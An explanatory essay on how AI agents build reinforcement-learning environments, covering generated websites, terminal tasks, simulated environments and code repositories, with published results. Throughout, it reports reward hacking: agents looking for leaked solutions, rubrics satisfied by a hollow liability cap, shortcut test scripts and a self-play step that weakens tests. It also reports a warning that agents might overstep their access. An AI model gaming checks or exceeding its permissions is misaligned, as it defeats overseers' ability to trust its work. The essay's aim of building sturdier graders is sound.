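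The checklist for an environment has to change when agents build it instead of people. In *CodeMidas* (2026), agents prepare coding tasks by removing part of a program for the model to rebuild. The agents can leave behind files that reveal the missing code, so a cleanup step removes those files along with compiled and cached copies of the code.

Trial rollouts then reveal problems that the instructions didn't cover. In CodeMidas, agents attempt the tasks before training begins, and some deliberately look for leaked solutions. In Xiaomi's process, agents explore an environment and write tasks with rubrics, and an auditing agent reads four trial rollouts of each task. The auditing agent does roughly what a Mechanize engineer does with transcripts, but at a much larger scale and with less time for each task. Xiaomi also bases some tasks on real requests from its employees, which show the builder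 what people want from a model without the employees having to design anything.

Builders can obtain professional knowledge through interviews. Invisible Technologies, which sells environments, describes a platform that interviews an experienced professional, turns the answers into working software and sends any technical questions back in plain language. A healthcare administrator could then build an environment without programming. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) also puts interviewing the expert first on its list of jobs that AI agents could speed up. Neither source compares the resulting environments with those built by other methods, and an interview captures only what the expert can put into words.

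### What still depends on judgement

People have written much more about how tasks can fail than about how to choose worthwhile ones. Bercovich, for example, explains why a test should not require a particular software library, but concedes that reviewers may misjudge a task's difficulty. Reviewers also disagree about how much a prompt should specify. Bercovich wants shorter instructions than most of them do, because each extra detail could introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss.

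Guidelines do not guarantee good writing either. The most common fault Bercovich sees is instructions written by a language model, which tend to be wordy, over-organized and full of help for the agent. He recommends writing them by hand or heavily editing the model's draft. He was reviewing whatever people chose to submit, so his observations do not show how well a model would do with a good template and several rounds of criticism.

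Slow feedback makes the remaining knowledge hard to acquire. Corbitt builds environments for CoreWeave's customers and has trouble finding engineers who can do it well. A designer may not discover a mistake until after training, when the model turns out to have learned a trick for raising its score. Outside vendors also often cannot see how a lab uses what they sell. A lab that records which tasks led to real improvement could give an AI builder more feedback than most human designers ever get.

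Records of past results cannot settle what a model ought to do. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects that defining what people want will be the last part of the work left to humans. Schulman says the teams that refine models after their initial training are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations. That work is broader than building environments, but every grader includes a decision about how the model should behave.

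### Patel, Wu and the case for experts

People disagree about who needs to have this knowledge. Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers. Patel reasoned that much of AI research consists of well-defined problems with measurable results, and that AI had recently made rapid progress on such problems in mathematics.

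Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the difficult part, which is defining the measure a model should improve on. Much of that definition comes from the data and environments. Wu considers "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming" to be most of the task of building artificial general intelligence. The revenue grader is a small example, since the first attempt to formalize "a good summary" rewarded the wrong total.

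In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that good measures of general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that the people who improve training data are mostly machine-learning researchers with no other specialism. A study he commissioned, carried out with the Princeton student Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and the generation of synthetic text, neither of which required experts in the subjects the text covered.

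This evidence concerns the text that models learn from before RL. Someone who filters web pages about contract law chooses among explanations that other people, some of them lawyers, have already written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quality of data from its coverage. Filtering improves quality, but it cannot add a skill that the data never shows, such as the steps an analyst takes to build a financial model when only finished models are available. Patel's study therefore leaves Wu's objection about environments largely unanswered.

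Patel had earlier put much more weight on specialists. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimated that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, such as lawyers who draft securities filings, to write example answers and rubrics. The two positions are compatible if filtering drives progress in early training and expert work matters more in RL. But in that case, the later study provides little evidence about who should build environments.

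The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine-learning skill for creating tasks. This was one person's ranking, but other interviewees made compatible points about product sense and long experience with models. Invisible Technologies, which sells access to experts, goes further and says that domain expertise limits how good an environment can be, though it accepts that a lab's own staff can cover coding and mathematics.

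Mechanize's founders, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that cheap, repetitive labelling was enough for early chatbots but cannot teach a model to manage a large software project. They want full-time specialists who develop environments over months, and they consider even highly skilled contractors unsuitable if they work sporadically and lack context. Much of what such specialists know is tacit, meaning that they can apply it more easily than explain it. The essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs, and it does not compare full-time specialists with contractors.

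*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) reports a contractor's experience that gives the argument some support. "Katya", a former journalist and content marketer, worked through Mercor writing sample questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Nobody told her which company's model she was training or what the work was for, and the project ended within days. Someone in that position can describe good writing but can't know which of the model's failures matter. However, a company could give a part-time contractor the information she lacked.

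### Mathematics and legal drafting as test cases

Patel's position fits mathematics well. Adapting competition questions for DAPO required an understanding of training and grading, but the exam-setters had already supplied the mathematical expertise. Written proofs are harder to check, but DeepSeek has trained a model to judge them, with a further check on its judgements. A mathematician can also write a good problem without months of background on a project, so the case for full-time specialists is weaker here.

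Wu's objection applies less when tasks are graded on whether the answer is correct, but it still applies to the choice of which mathematics to teach. A grader that is impossible to game can still reward a skill that helps little elsewhere, which was one founder's complaint about mathematics tasks. Problems harder than those in existing exams may also need an expert to write them, at least until models can do so reliably.

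Software is a poor test of Patel's view, though it appears to support it. Machine-learning researchers write code for a living, so their success with coding environments cannot show that domain knowledge is unnecessary. Even in software, tests leave out some of what good work requires. Besiroglu and colleagues want an infrastructure engineer's environment to cover security, fault recovery and growth in demand, and code can pass simple tests while neglecting all three.

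Researchers are much less likely to manage alone in legal drafting. For a task such as writing a clause that limits a supplier's liability, a researcher who has read a few contracts might write a rubric that checks only whether the clause states a maximum amount and lists exceptions. A model could satisfy both criteria by capping liability at $5 million "except for any breach of this agreement". That exception leaves the cap with almost nothing to limit, which is the same kind of problem as the $108,000 total, and a commercial lawyer would see it immediately.

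A lawyer could still write a bad rubric. One who has never watched a model exploit a grader might list everything a good clause contains but forget to check whether the parts work together. A useful environment needs both domain knowledge and design skill, whether they come from one person or two. The founder who named both domain knowledge and expert prompting therefore described the requirement better than people who ask for only one.

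AI can supply part of the legal knowledge, since current models contain a great deal of it. A model asked to find exceptions that defeat the cap would probably find this one. Once a lawyer has identified the fault, a builder can add a question about it to the template and apply it to thousands of clauses. The best argument against hiring an expert for every task is that much of the work calls for ordinary care and the rarer insights can be reused.

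It works less well for standards that nobody has managed to state. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Sanderson suggests that models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one but may prefer an uninsightful piece to one that people would want to read. Patel adds that every sentence of an essay is part of the finished product, whereas a program can be untidy and still work. Contracts are like essays here, because the parties may later argue over any word. A model acting as judge could reward a clause that sounds as if a careful lawyer wrote it but would fail in a dispute.

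Besiroglu and colleagues use law as an example, arguing that a simple scoring script cannot show whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Their preference for full-time staff makes sense for a simulated negotiation that runs for weeks and must stay consistent. It is less convincing for a task involving a single clause. A lawyer who designs tasks full-time also stops seeing new disputes, while a contractor who still practises knows what clients and courts now object to.

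Good lawyers also disagree about some clauses. One may want the lowest cap the other side will accept, while another may prefer a moderate cap that gets the contract signed sooner. The rubric has to favour one approach or allow for both. Corbitt has heard that some labs discard a vendor's rubric and write their own because they believe they have better information about what good work looks like. A lab that does this for legal tasks still needs someone who can recognize a clause that will fail.

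## Generating a complete environment from a description

Some pipelines need only a short description of a website or app, with no existing software and no expert. DeepSeek used a pipeline to create environments for V3.2 but did not release it, so outsiders know much more about Agent World Model, which researchers at the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake published in February 2026. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they started with the names of 100 popular websites and ended with 1,000 working environments. The researchers designed the process and wrote the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the databases, tools, tasks and graders.

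An invented booking system for a clinic called Harbour Street can illustrate each stage. Agent World Model's list includes a similar appointment centre, ClinicConnect.

### Proposing scenarios and tasks

Given a few existing examples, GPT-5 proposed new websites and apps and described each in 150 to 300 words. The prompt limited it to services whose data a model can make up convincingly, such as a clinic, whose records are mainly names, dates and booking statuses. This ruled out news sites, search engines and translation services, because their value depends on real articles, a real index or a real translation model.

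A language model then removed scenarios in which users mostly read and kept those in which they create, change and delete records. Another filter compared the descriptions numerically and dropped any too similar to one already on the list. Limits on the number of scenarios in each category kept online shops from dominating the list.

GPT-5 wrote ten tasks for each of the 1,000 scenarios before any software existed, and these tasks served as the software's requirements. Every task had to include the necessary details and be possible through software tools alone, with the user already logged in. One of Harbour Street's ten tasks might be to move the user's appointment with Dr Okafor on 12 March to the same doctor's first free slot after 15 March.

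### Building the database and its tools

GPT-5 next worked out which database tables the ten tasks required, created only those, and filled them with sample records. The records had to make every task possible and include some that did not match the request. Part of Harbour Street's table of slots might look like this, with the current user as patient 1 and the correct final state in the last column:

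| Slot | Doctor | Time | Patient before | Patient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Okafor | 12 March, 10:00 | 1 | – |
| 42 | Okafor | 16 March, 09:00 | 7 | 7 |
| 43 | Okafor | 17 March, 11:30 | – | 1 |
| 44 | Okafor | 18 March, 09:00 | – | – |
| 45 | Lindqvist | 16 March, 14:00 | – | – |

Slot 42 is earlier, but another patient has it, and slot 45 belongs to a different doctor. The right choice is slot 43.

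A model in training can change the database only through tools. In early trials, GPT-5 often produced inconsistent code when it wrote more than 30 tools in one go, so it now writes a specification first, listing each tool's inputs and outputs, and then a Python program that implements them. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. After requesting the list of tools and looking up free slots, the model would make a call such as this:

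`move_appointment(from_slot=41, to_slot=43)`

The program changes both rows and returns the new booking. If the model checks the schedule ten steps later, the database still contains the change. On average, an Agent World Model environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

### Grading the result and repairing errors

For each task, GPT-5 also writes a function that compares the database before and after the rollout. In this simplified version for Harbour Street, `before` and `after` give the patient in each slot:

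```python
def evidence(before, after):
    others = [slot for slot in before if slot not in (41, 43)]
    return {
        "old_slot_is_free": after[41] is None,
        "patient_1_has_new_slot": after[43] == 1,
        "other_slots_unchanged": all(after[s] == before[s] for s in others),
    }
```

The last check would catch a model that moved the appointment but also cancelled another patient's visit. The function supplies evidence to a judging model, which also reads the rollout and decides the score. A completed task scores 1, partial completion scores 0.1 and anything else scores 0. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a score of −1.

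Wang and colleagues added the judge because checks that use only code can give the wrong result when the software is imperfect. In one rollout, the database looked unchanged even though the model had done what the task required. The results of the code checks can also correct the judge. In another rollout, the model created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to it. Every tool reported success, but the database check showed that the original event had not changed.

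When a component failed to run, another model call summarized the error message and GPT-5 tried again, up to five times. The first attempt worked for 88.3 per cent of databases, 88.2 per cent of sample datasets and 86.8 per cent of programs. A database could pass with up to a tenth of its tables failing. A program had to start, respond to a status check and list its tools, but this stage did not test whether each tool did the right thing. The whole process cost about $57 in GPT-5 usage for every 100 environments.

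### Training models in the generated environments

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's openly available model, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They had only enough computing power to use 526 of the environments and 3,315 tasks. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts for each of 64 tasks, so 1,024 separate copies of the environments ran at every training step. Training lasted up to 96 steps, but only 32 for the largest model.

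The models were tested on three benchmarks that supplied none of the training tasks. BFCLv3 measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. In τ²-bench, the model serves simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. In MCP-Universe, it uses real online services for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis.

The comparison included each model before the extra training and two alternatives. The first, "simulator", used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 acted as the environment and made up the tools' responses. The second, EnvScaler, is a set of 191 AI-built environments whose makers did not release a 14-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages, and the τ²-bench scores are success rates on a single attempt.

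| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 55.52 | 54.06 | 64.50 |
| | 8B | 53.83 | 52.53 | 36.83 | 65.94 |
| | 14B | 61.25 | 67.68 | – | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 28.96 | 22.57 |
| | 8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 39.39 | 33.45 |
| | 14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | – | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 6.15 | 4.47 | 6.70 |
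| | 8B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | – | 12.29 |

Agent World Model improved on the starting model and beat the simulator in all nine comparisons. EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-bench, possibly because its makers generated environments from existing tasks that resemble the benchmark's, but it lowered the 8B model's score on BFCLv3 by 17 points.

Some of the gains are small. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, so the 4B model solved one more task than before, while the 8B model went from 12 to 20. On BFCLv3, most of the 8B model's improvement came from requests that take a single turn. Its scores in two single-turn categories rose from about 60 to 80 per cent and from 58 to 72 per cent. Its multi-turn score rose only from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent, although the environments were meant to teach long sequences of actions.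 The penalty for badly formed calls may explain part of the single-turn gain. It probably also made the 8B model use tools too readily, since its score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 per cent on questions that test whether a model invents calls it should not make.

Adding the judge to the code's evidence raised the 8B model's score on BFCLv3 from 60.0 to 65.9 per cent. With the judge alone, the model scored 55.5 per cent.

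The number of environments mattered too. Training the 4B model on 10 environments made it much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to those few. Performance improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview on a researcher's website, interprets this as diminishing returns and points to the same pattern in another project.

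### AutoEnv and the losses at each stage

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which came out three months before Agent World Model, generates small, game-like worlds. A language model turns a theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards, and then into a structured specification. Coding agents write the program in three layers. One contains the rules, another determines what the player can see, and the third presents it as text or images, so the same rules can appear in different forms. In some of the worlds, poison restores health and water reduces it, so a model has to learn from what happens rather than rely on the words' usual meanings.

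The coding agents also write a program that produces new levels and one that estimates the highest possible score. After the agents repair what they can, each environment goes through three checks. First, a simple agent plays briefly to see whether the program crashes. Second, the level generator has to produce levels with reachable goals. Third, to test reliability, a weaker model (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-V3.1) both play. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the researchers assume the rewards are close to random and discard the environment.

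Of 100 themes, 90.0 per cent produced a program that ran. Of those programs, 96.7 per cent generated valid levels, and 74.7 per cent of the remainder passed the reliability check. Each rate applies only to environments that survived the previous check, so the overall rate is the product:

0.900 × 0.967 × 0.747 = 0.650

The percentages correspond to these numbers of environments:

| Source of themes | Themes | Ran | Generated valid levels | Passed reliability check |
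|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75 | 66 | 64 | 45 |
| Language model with human review | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 87 | 65 |

Agent World Model's database, sample data and program stages succeed 88.3, 88.2 and 86.8 per cent of the time, respectively. If their failures were independent, only about 68 per cent of environments would get through all three stages without a repair, so repairs that take little effort are valuable.

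Human review of the themes raised AutoEnv's overall success rate from 60 to 80 per cent, mainly by removing vague or redundant descriptions that led to contradictory rules. The review took place before any code was written. Only 25 themes were reviewed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report an average cost of $4.12 per environment.

The reliability check detects rewards that have little to do with skill, but it would miss a loophole that the stronger model exploits more often than the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the 65 surviving environments to test how agents learn, so their results do not show how much a model would gain from RL on such environments.

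### Generating terminal tasks

A pipeline for command-line tasks has less to build, because Linux and its tools already exist. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, divide the work into four stages:

1. A language model receives a random combination of category, complexity and setting. It writes a request and a hidden set of notes containing exact file contents and the expected result.
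2. The model writes the instructions for setting up a sandbox, along with tests of its starting state. It has up to three rounds to make them work.
3. The model writes tests for the finished task. These must fail at the start, so that doing nothing cannot earn a reward.
4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times. The task stays if at least one attempt succeeds.

For Harbour Street, such a task might be to search a folder of log files for every patient with two bookings on the same day. The search commands are the real ones, so there is no copy of an application that could contain mistakes, but the files, the request or the tests still could.

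The last stage discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. The researchers trained three small models on them with PPO, an older method than GRPO. They then tested the models on new generated tasks and on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model | Generated tasks, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
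| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B, after imitating a stronger model | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Very little of the improvement carried over to tasks unlike those used in training. The second model gained more than 42 points on generated tasks but about one point on Terminal-Bench. The best Terminal-Bench result was 6.7 per cent, or six of 89 tasks. The models were small and had a limited number of turns, and many failures came from repeating the same commands until time ran out.

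The filter also limits what a model can learn from the tasks. When o3 fails all 16 attempts, the task may be impossible or just too hard for o3, so the filter discards good difficult tasks along with broken ones. Roughly half of the remaining tasks are easy enough that o3 solved them on every attempt. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks look more like programming puzzles than the vague requests people make at work. They suggest having people write more natural requests or check the tasks, though this would make the process slower and more expensive.

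Other researchers soon adopted the approach. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) lists seven projects from 2026 that generate terminal environments from scratch, including this one. *SETA* (2026) released more than 4,500 environments, some converted from existing material and others made by varying environments it already had.

### Using a language model as the environment

A language model can also simulate the environment without a program. When the model in training calls `move_appointment`, the other model generates a made-up response from the clinic's system.

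Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method in DreamGym, a system developed at Meta and described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They started with recordings of agents using real test environments and had a language model explain why each action led to its result. They then trained an 8B Llama model on the recordings and explanations. During RL, this model receives the task, the history so far and a few similar past interactions. It reasons about the latest action, describes the new situation and decides whether the agent has succeeded. It also writes harder variations of the tasks that the agent sometimes fails.

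An 8B agent trained with GRPO in DreamGym came close to matching agents trained in the real environments. It scored 63.9 per cent on an online shopping test and 66.3 per cent on household tasks in a simulated home, compared with 65.0 and 70.9 per cent for agents trained on 80,000 real interactions. A short period of practice in the real environments after DreamGym raised the scores to 75.0 and 75.9 per cent.

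WebArena is a set of realistic websites that are hard to reset for training. In one comparison there, agents trained in DreamGym succeeded on 9.1 per cent of tasks, against 6.1 per cent for agents trained in the real environment. The paper claims an improvement of over 30 per cent on WebArena, which must be a relative gain, since agents trained purely in DreamGym succeeded on between 9.1 and 14.5 per cent of tasks.

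### Consistency, cost and coverage

Executable code keeps track of changes far more reliably than a language model does. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the contents of a database, a tool call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the reply and every change to the database. They were almost always right when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they predicted the whole new state correctly in only 10 to 23 per cent of cases.

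Moving an appointment at Harbour Street changes two fields. For calls with one or two changes, the models got the new state right 22 to 50 per cent of the time. With five changes, no model exceeded 4 per cent. The reply often looked right even when the state was wrong, so a simulated clinic might confirm the move but keep the old slot occupied. The error would be hidden from the model in training until a later step contradicted the confirmation.

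The test was strict because some answers included values, such as the exact time of an operation, that nobody can predict without running the code. The main results also come from models with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning helps. Removing it from DreamGym's environment model cut the shopping score from 63.9 to 55.8 per cent. They argue that training needs varied and plausible experience more than perfect realism, and their shopping results support this for fairly short tasks. In Agent World Model's direct comparison, however, code did better than the simulator at every model size. The simulator was GPT-5 without special training for the role, so a trained one might have come closer.

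Once written, a code environment is also cheaper to run per training step than a simulated one. With 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns each, a simulated environment could need more than 20,000 model calls per training step. Agent World Model needs at most 1,024 calls to its judge, which cost about $1.80 in total. Training on real websites can take more time and computing than either. In Chen and colleagues' WebArena experiment, DreamGym used between a third and a fifth of the training time and computing that the real environment required.

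A language model can cover situations that are hard to program. It can write the news articles that Agent World Model avoids or play a patient who explains a problem badly. Its accuracy depends on what it has learned. Agents trained on DreamGym's shopping tasks improved at using other websites, but neither kind of web training carried over well to the household tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes generated code, by contrast, as easy to verify and reuse, but each new environment needs its own program.

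The two can be combined. Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), names such combinations as a promising direction. At Harbour Street, code could keep track of the appointments while a language model played the receptionist.

### Shallow worlds and repeated themes

Each Agent World Model environment contains only what its ten tasks need. A real clinic has referrals, insurance rules, appointments of different lengths and slots kept free for emergencies. If none of the tasks mentions these, nothing prompts GPT-5 to include them. A clinic administrator would know that they cause many booking difficulties, so an expert could improve the environment here without writing any code.

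Each rollout also has its own copy of the database, so no other patient can take slot 43 while the model is deciding. The user is always logged in, and the tasks do not teach a model to respect limits on what it may see or change. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that does more than it was asked could access private data or make changes it cannot undo.

Tasks in a shallow world can still be difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6 per cent of Agent World Model's tasks within 20 steps, and each of the three Qwen3 models never solved about a quarter of its training tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some may be impossible, given the number of faults in the software.

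Themes recur despite the filters. A random sample of 100 scenarios includes three pet-sitting services (PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop), two marketplaces for virtual goods and two volunteer-scheduling programs. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across environments and very little overlap in tool names. Those measurements can rule out copied code without establishing whether a third pet-sitting service teaches a model anything new. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism.

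### Buggy copies of real applications

Agent World Model also includes simplified versions of real products, such as Spotify, Gmail, Jira and Salesforce. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of its environments, it found at least one bug in 74 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83. GPT-5.1 judged that bugs made 14.0 per cent of the tasks impossible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the figure at 11.5 per cent. On the same measure, about half of EnvScaler's tasks were blocked. The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about "buggy" AI-written websites was describing a similar problem.

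The researchers traced 44 per cent of the bugs they inspected to unusual inputs that the code did not handle. The prompt probably contributed, because it prohibited error handling and any validation beyond data types. Such code would check that a slot number at Harbour Street is a whole number, but might not check that the slot is free. A model that chose slot 42 would then overwrite patient 7's booking and receive a confirmation. The grader would catch the mistake, but the model would never practise recovering from the refusal that a real booking system would give.

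The repair process misses bugs like this because they don't crash the program. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5, 99 per cent of its programs passed the start-up test, but 89 per cent of its environments contained bugs.

One tool in the Spotify copy is documented as returning playlists that the user owns or that others have shared with them, but the abridged code that Wang and colleagues published returns only the user's own. The copy also requires each of a user's playlists to have a different name, whereas real Spotify allows duplicates. A model could learn from the first fault to treat shared playlists as nonexistent, and from the second to rename playlists unnecessarily. A grader based on the same database would not detect either error.

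About 4 per cent of rollouts in training hit a visible environment error, usually after the model took a specific action that the code could not handle. Wang and colleagues gave these rollouts a score of 0, so if other attempts at the same task succeed, GRPO makes the action that triggered the error less likely, even if it would have worked in the real application. Prime Intellect instead leaves out rollouts in which the sandbox crashes.

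Wang and colleagues suggest having a language model look for logical errors before training, with human inspection where the budget allows. A daily Spotify user could find the playlist faults quickly. The risk is lower for an invented service such as Harbour Street, because the model can't learn false information about a real product from it.

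## Turning existing software and records into training tasks

An AI builder can start with software that people already use instead of inventing an imitation of Spotify or a clinic. A mature program reflects years of decisions about unusual inputs, and its tests and past repairs can supply a grader and a reference solution. Li and colleagues place this "real-world-driven" approach between environments built around particular tasks and worlds written from scratch. The builder is limited to software that exists and that it can get running.

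The approach suits code repositories especially well because they keep a program, its tests and its history together. Programmers have already contributed most of the expertise while doing other work.

### From a repository to a task

Suppose an agent starts with the date library from the earlier example. It installs the library in a container, a sealed package with everything the program needs to run, and runs the existing tests. Installation was a serious obstacle for earlier projects. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* released 64,689 bug reports and requests without a working environment, about 27 times as many as it released with one.

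Next, the agent needs a fault. The library uses this rule to decide whether a year has a 29 February:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The agent deletes the final condition:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The library now treats every century year as an ordinary year, which is right for 1900 but wrong for 2000. Its existing tests show the difference:

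| Test | Original code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 is not a leap year | pass | pass |
| 2024 is a leap year | pass | pass |
| 1900 is not a leap year | pass | pass |
| 2000 is a leap year | pass | fail |

The test for 2000 becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the other three must keep passing. A language model reads the fault and the failed test and writes the problem statement, perhaps a complaint that the library rejects 29 February 2000, with two lines of code that reproduce the error. The reference solution restores the missing condition. The agent runs the tests on the faulty code, then applies the reference solution and runs them again. It keeps the task only if the test for 2000 fails the first time and passes the second.

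If the library had no test for the year 2000, the fault would not make any test fail, and the agent would have to discard it or write a new test. Having too few tests also weakens the grader, because a model could add an exception for 2000 and earn full marks even though the library would still be wrong about 2400.

The agent can also restore a bug from the project's history by reverting its fix and keeping the tests that came with it, as in SWE-bench.

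### Inserting faults with SWE-smith

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) inserted faults into 128 popular Python projects to produce 50,137 tasks. An agent had up to 100 steps to install each project and run its tests. A person then checked the installation and testing instructions and made sure that more than 80 per cent of the tests passed. All tasks from one project share a container, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that a separate container for each task, as in SWE-bench, would have needed at least 50 terabytes.

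They created faults in five ways and kept those that broke at least one passing test:

| Source of the fault | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Several smaller faults combined | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| A language model deliberately adds a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A program makes a random edit, such as removing a condition | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
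| A language model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 |

Deliberate bugs were the most plentiful faults but the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 507 successful rollouts from each of four sources and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. The model scored 5.7 per cent after training on deliberate bugs, compared with 8.6 for random edits, 8.8 for rewritten functions and 9.2 for undone changes. A model rewriting a function isn't asked to introduce a bug, so its errors may be closer to the mistakes programmers make. Training with model-written problem statements led to a score of 7.7 per cent, about the same as the 7.8 per cent with the original human-written ones.

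One researcher spent about 20 hours on the project, mostly checking installations at roughly seven minutes each. Running the models cost $1,360, which included writing problem statements for only 10,000 of the bugs. Writing them for the rest, at the average price of 2.5 cents each, would have added about $1,000.

The main training result came from imitation, without RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 8,686 of the tasks, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 5,016 of the successful attempts. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2 per cent. Because the model learned from Claude's demonstrations, the gain can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

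Two projects extend the method. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) screened more than 1,000 repositories, kept 77 and generated about 140,000 candidate bugs from them. The model that writes the bugs first reads the tests to identify the behaviour they protect. *SWE-at-Scale* (October 2026) tries to make the bugs more realistic by training a nine-billion-parameter model on 13,407 real repairs from 688 repositories. Bugs from two versions of the system were judged more likely to occur in real development in 55.9 and 61.2 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage.

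### Mining real changes on GitHub

The largest collection is built from records of past software changes. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team searched 33.3 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the code-hosting site GitHub. The team filtered out very large changes and those without tests, and gave priority to changes linked to a bug report or request, which left about a million.

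For each of these, a language model separated the repair from the changes to the tests. A building agent then installed the project and wrote a script that should fail on the old code and succeed on the new. The agent had one tool to apply the repair and another to remove it, so it could check its script and try again. In a trial, this checking raised the success rate from 82.6 to 94 per cent.

A script can tell the two versions apart without running the code. For the leap-year bug, it could search the file for the text `year % 400`. Another model call therefore inspects each script and rejects such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the versions in 85.0 per cent of 320 test cases, but the rate was only 77.8 per cent when shortcuts were excluded. The Qwen team trained a cheaper model to write the scripts, and its rate without shortcuts was slightly higher, at 78.4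 per cent.

In full production, 75.9 per cent of attempts succeeded. Adding 90,571 tasks from changes with no linked report brought the total to 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. That is about 2.4 per cent of the original pull requests, but about 330 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym had 14 months earlier. People labelled examples for testing an automated quality judge, which agreed with them 78.7 per cent of the time, but they did not set up the projects one by one. Some tasks still have vague descriptions, unsuitable containers or tests that don't match the request.

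The RL result is the most direct evidence that models can learn from these tasks. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved from about 32 per cent to a peak of 42.0 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python. In a separate experiment, a larger model trained to imitate 500,000 successful rollouts improved from about 31 to over 46 per cent on the same benchmark and from 50.3 to over 61 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

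Other projects from 2026 also discarded nearly everything they found. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained 100,000 tasks from six million pull requests, using separate agents for installation, tests and problem statements. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept only changes that made more tests pass and broke none. Their models did better than those trained on as many or more rollouts from other collections, so a strict filter can be worth having fewer tasks.

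A missing bug report is easier to replace than a missing test. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) published 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. It also published more than 120,000 additional tasks for which a model wrote the problem statements from the programmers' descriptions of their changes.

### Models that set themselves bugs to fix

SWE-smith's bugs stay the same as the model in training improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) jointly trained one model to create bugs and repair them. The system, developed mainly at Meta, needs no bug reports or instructions for running tests, but it does need repositories that someone has already installed in containers.

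In its first role, the model explores a repository and produces five files:

- a change that introduces the bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that reads the results
- a change that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug

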